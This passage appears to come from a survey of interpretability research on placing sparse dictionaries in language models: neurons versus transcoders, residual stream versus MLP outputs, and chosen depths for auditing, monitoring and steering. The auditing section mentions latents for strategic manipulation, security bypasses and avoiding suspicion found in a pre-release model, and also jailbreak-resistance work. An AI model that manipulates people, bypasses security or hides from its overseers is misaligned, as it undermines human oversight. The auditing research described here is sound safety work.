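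The copies were also the most reproducible part of the transcoders. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each had about a million latents, only about 22,000 in one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were neuron copies. At the same layer, the copies alone approximated the MLP's response to small input changes as well as the full transcoder did, while the remaining latents approximated it poorly.

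Transcoders still had advantages over neurons. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent responded to the phrase itself in 76% of cases, while the best neuron did so in almost none. Gemma 3 4B represented the colour red with three neurons that each had other meanings, and transcoder latents combined a few neurons into a cleaner feature. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a latent's, but its weaker activations were harder to interpret.

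These results weaken the claim that MLP neurons are too polysemantic to use, at least in later layers and for some tasks. They are less informative about why researchers chose the residual stream, because Shabalin and Piotrowski did not study dictionaries on it and their results on cross-layer superposition are preliminary. In two small cross-layer transcoders, latents that wrote strongly to later layers tended to resemble individual neurons less. Shabalin and Piotrowski took this as a sign that the connections across layers may not reflect the model's own computation. But we would expect the same pattern if these latents represented features that really are spread over several layers, since no single neuron would then match them.

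### Auditing, monitoring and steering

A team checking a model before release usually wants to know which concepts are active and whether they affect its behaviour, but may not need to know which layer computed them. A dictionary at one point in the residual stream suits this purpose, and Anthropic's recent auditing tools still work there. One tool consists of two language models, one trained to describe a residual stream vector in words and the other to rebuild the vector from that description. Anthropic used it when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In another experiment, researchers averaged the stream over a whole conversation turn before training a dictionary, because long transcripts contain too many token-level latents to review.

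Researchers have changed the depth more than the site. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder about two thirds of the way through the model. Its latents included ones for strategic manipulation, security bypasses and avoiding suspicion. The summary calls this a middle layer, but it is deeper than the halfway point used for Claude 3 Sonnet. The summary doesn't name the site or give a reason for the depth. A later layer would fit the results from Anthropic's eight-layer model, where the most abstract latents were found after the midpoint.

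Goodfire, an interpretability company, chose a similar depth for its public Llama 3.1 8B dictionary, which has 65,536 latents and decomposes the residual stream at layer 19 of 32, about 60% of the way through the model. *At the Edge of Understanding* uses this dictionary to detect unusual inputs, such as prompts full of typing errors, and to make the model more resistant to jailbreaks. The paper recommends choosing the layer by testing on held-out data, and adds that using middle-to-late layers is consistent with wider evidence. But it reports that the layer made little difference to detecting unusual inputs, so its results on that task provide little evidence about the best depth.

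In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B using public dictionaries for the residual stream at each model's middle layer. They had fine-tuned each model on facts it didn't know, which made it worse at recalling facts it did know, and steering with single latents restored part of the lost accuracy. They chose the middle because earlier research had found that models store factual associations there. That research located the associations largely in MLP layers, so, like the works Templeton and colleagues cited in 2024, it supports the choice of depth but not the choice of the residual stream.

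For Google DeepMind's latest suite, McDougall and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders and skip transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, with a wider range of sizes at four depths: 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. Google DeepMind recommends the residual stream dictionaries for finding and steering behavioural traits, and the transcoders for tracing circuits. *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* is an independent project to train a dictionary of 49,152 latents on the residual stream at every layer of one small model from the newer Gemma 4 family.

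Researchers can also use both sites together. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the residual stream to detect concepts such as toxicity, then used cross-layer transcoders to trace what produced each score. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the latents that mattered only to the toxicity score cut it from 103 to 41 without changing the next token. Removing the latents that mattered only to the next token changed that token every time but hardly affected the score. A model can therefore represent toxicity without showing it in the next token, and an auditor could still detect it in the residual stream. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, and in Llama 3.2 1B, removing the latents that mattered only to the truthfulness score left it almost unchanged.

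### Defaults, reuse and deliberate changes

These studies are not independent evidence for the residual stream. Goodfire released its Llama dictionary for only one layer, so anyone who uses it also adopts Goodfire's choice of site and depth. Dimakopoulos and colleagues had more options because the public suites for Llama and Gemma also include MLP outputs and many other layers. But by then the middle of the residual stream was already the common choice, and they did not report trying other sites.

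Availability also depends on compute and engineering. McDougall and colleagues released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The number of weights in these dictionaries grows with the square of the number of layers, so their absence from the larger models doesn't mean the team thought they would be less useful there. A laboratory may also release dictionaries publicly without relying on the method itself. Google DeepMind had already made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority when it released this suite, and said it hoped the dictionaries would be useful to others.

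A change of method is usually more informative than the continued use of an old one, because it takes extra work. Anthropic already knew how to train large dictionaries on the residual stream when it developed cross-layer transcoders. It estimated that training one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU. Its decision to build a more complicated method is fairly strong evidence that residual stream dictionaries did not meet its needs for tracing computation. The continued use of the stream in audits shows that it works well enough there, but is weaker evidence that it is the best site. A dictionary on MLP outputs might have worked too, and few teams seem to have tried one for audits.
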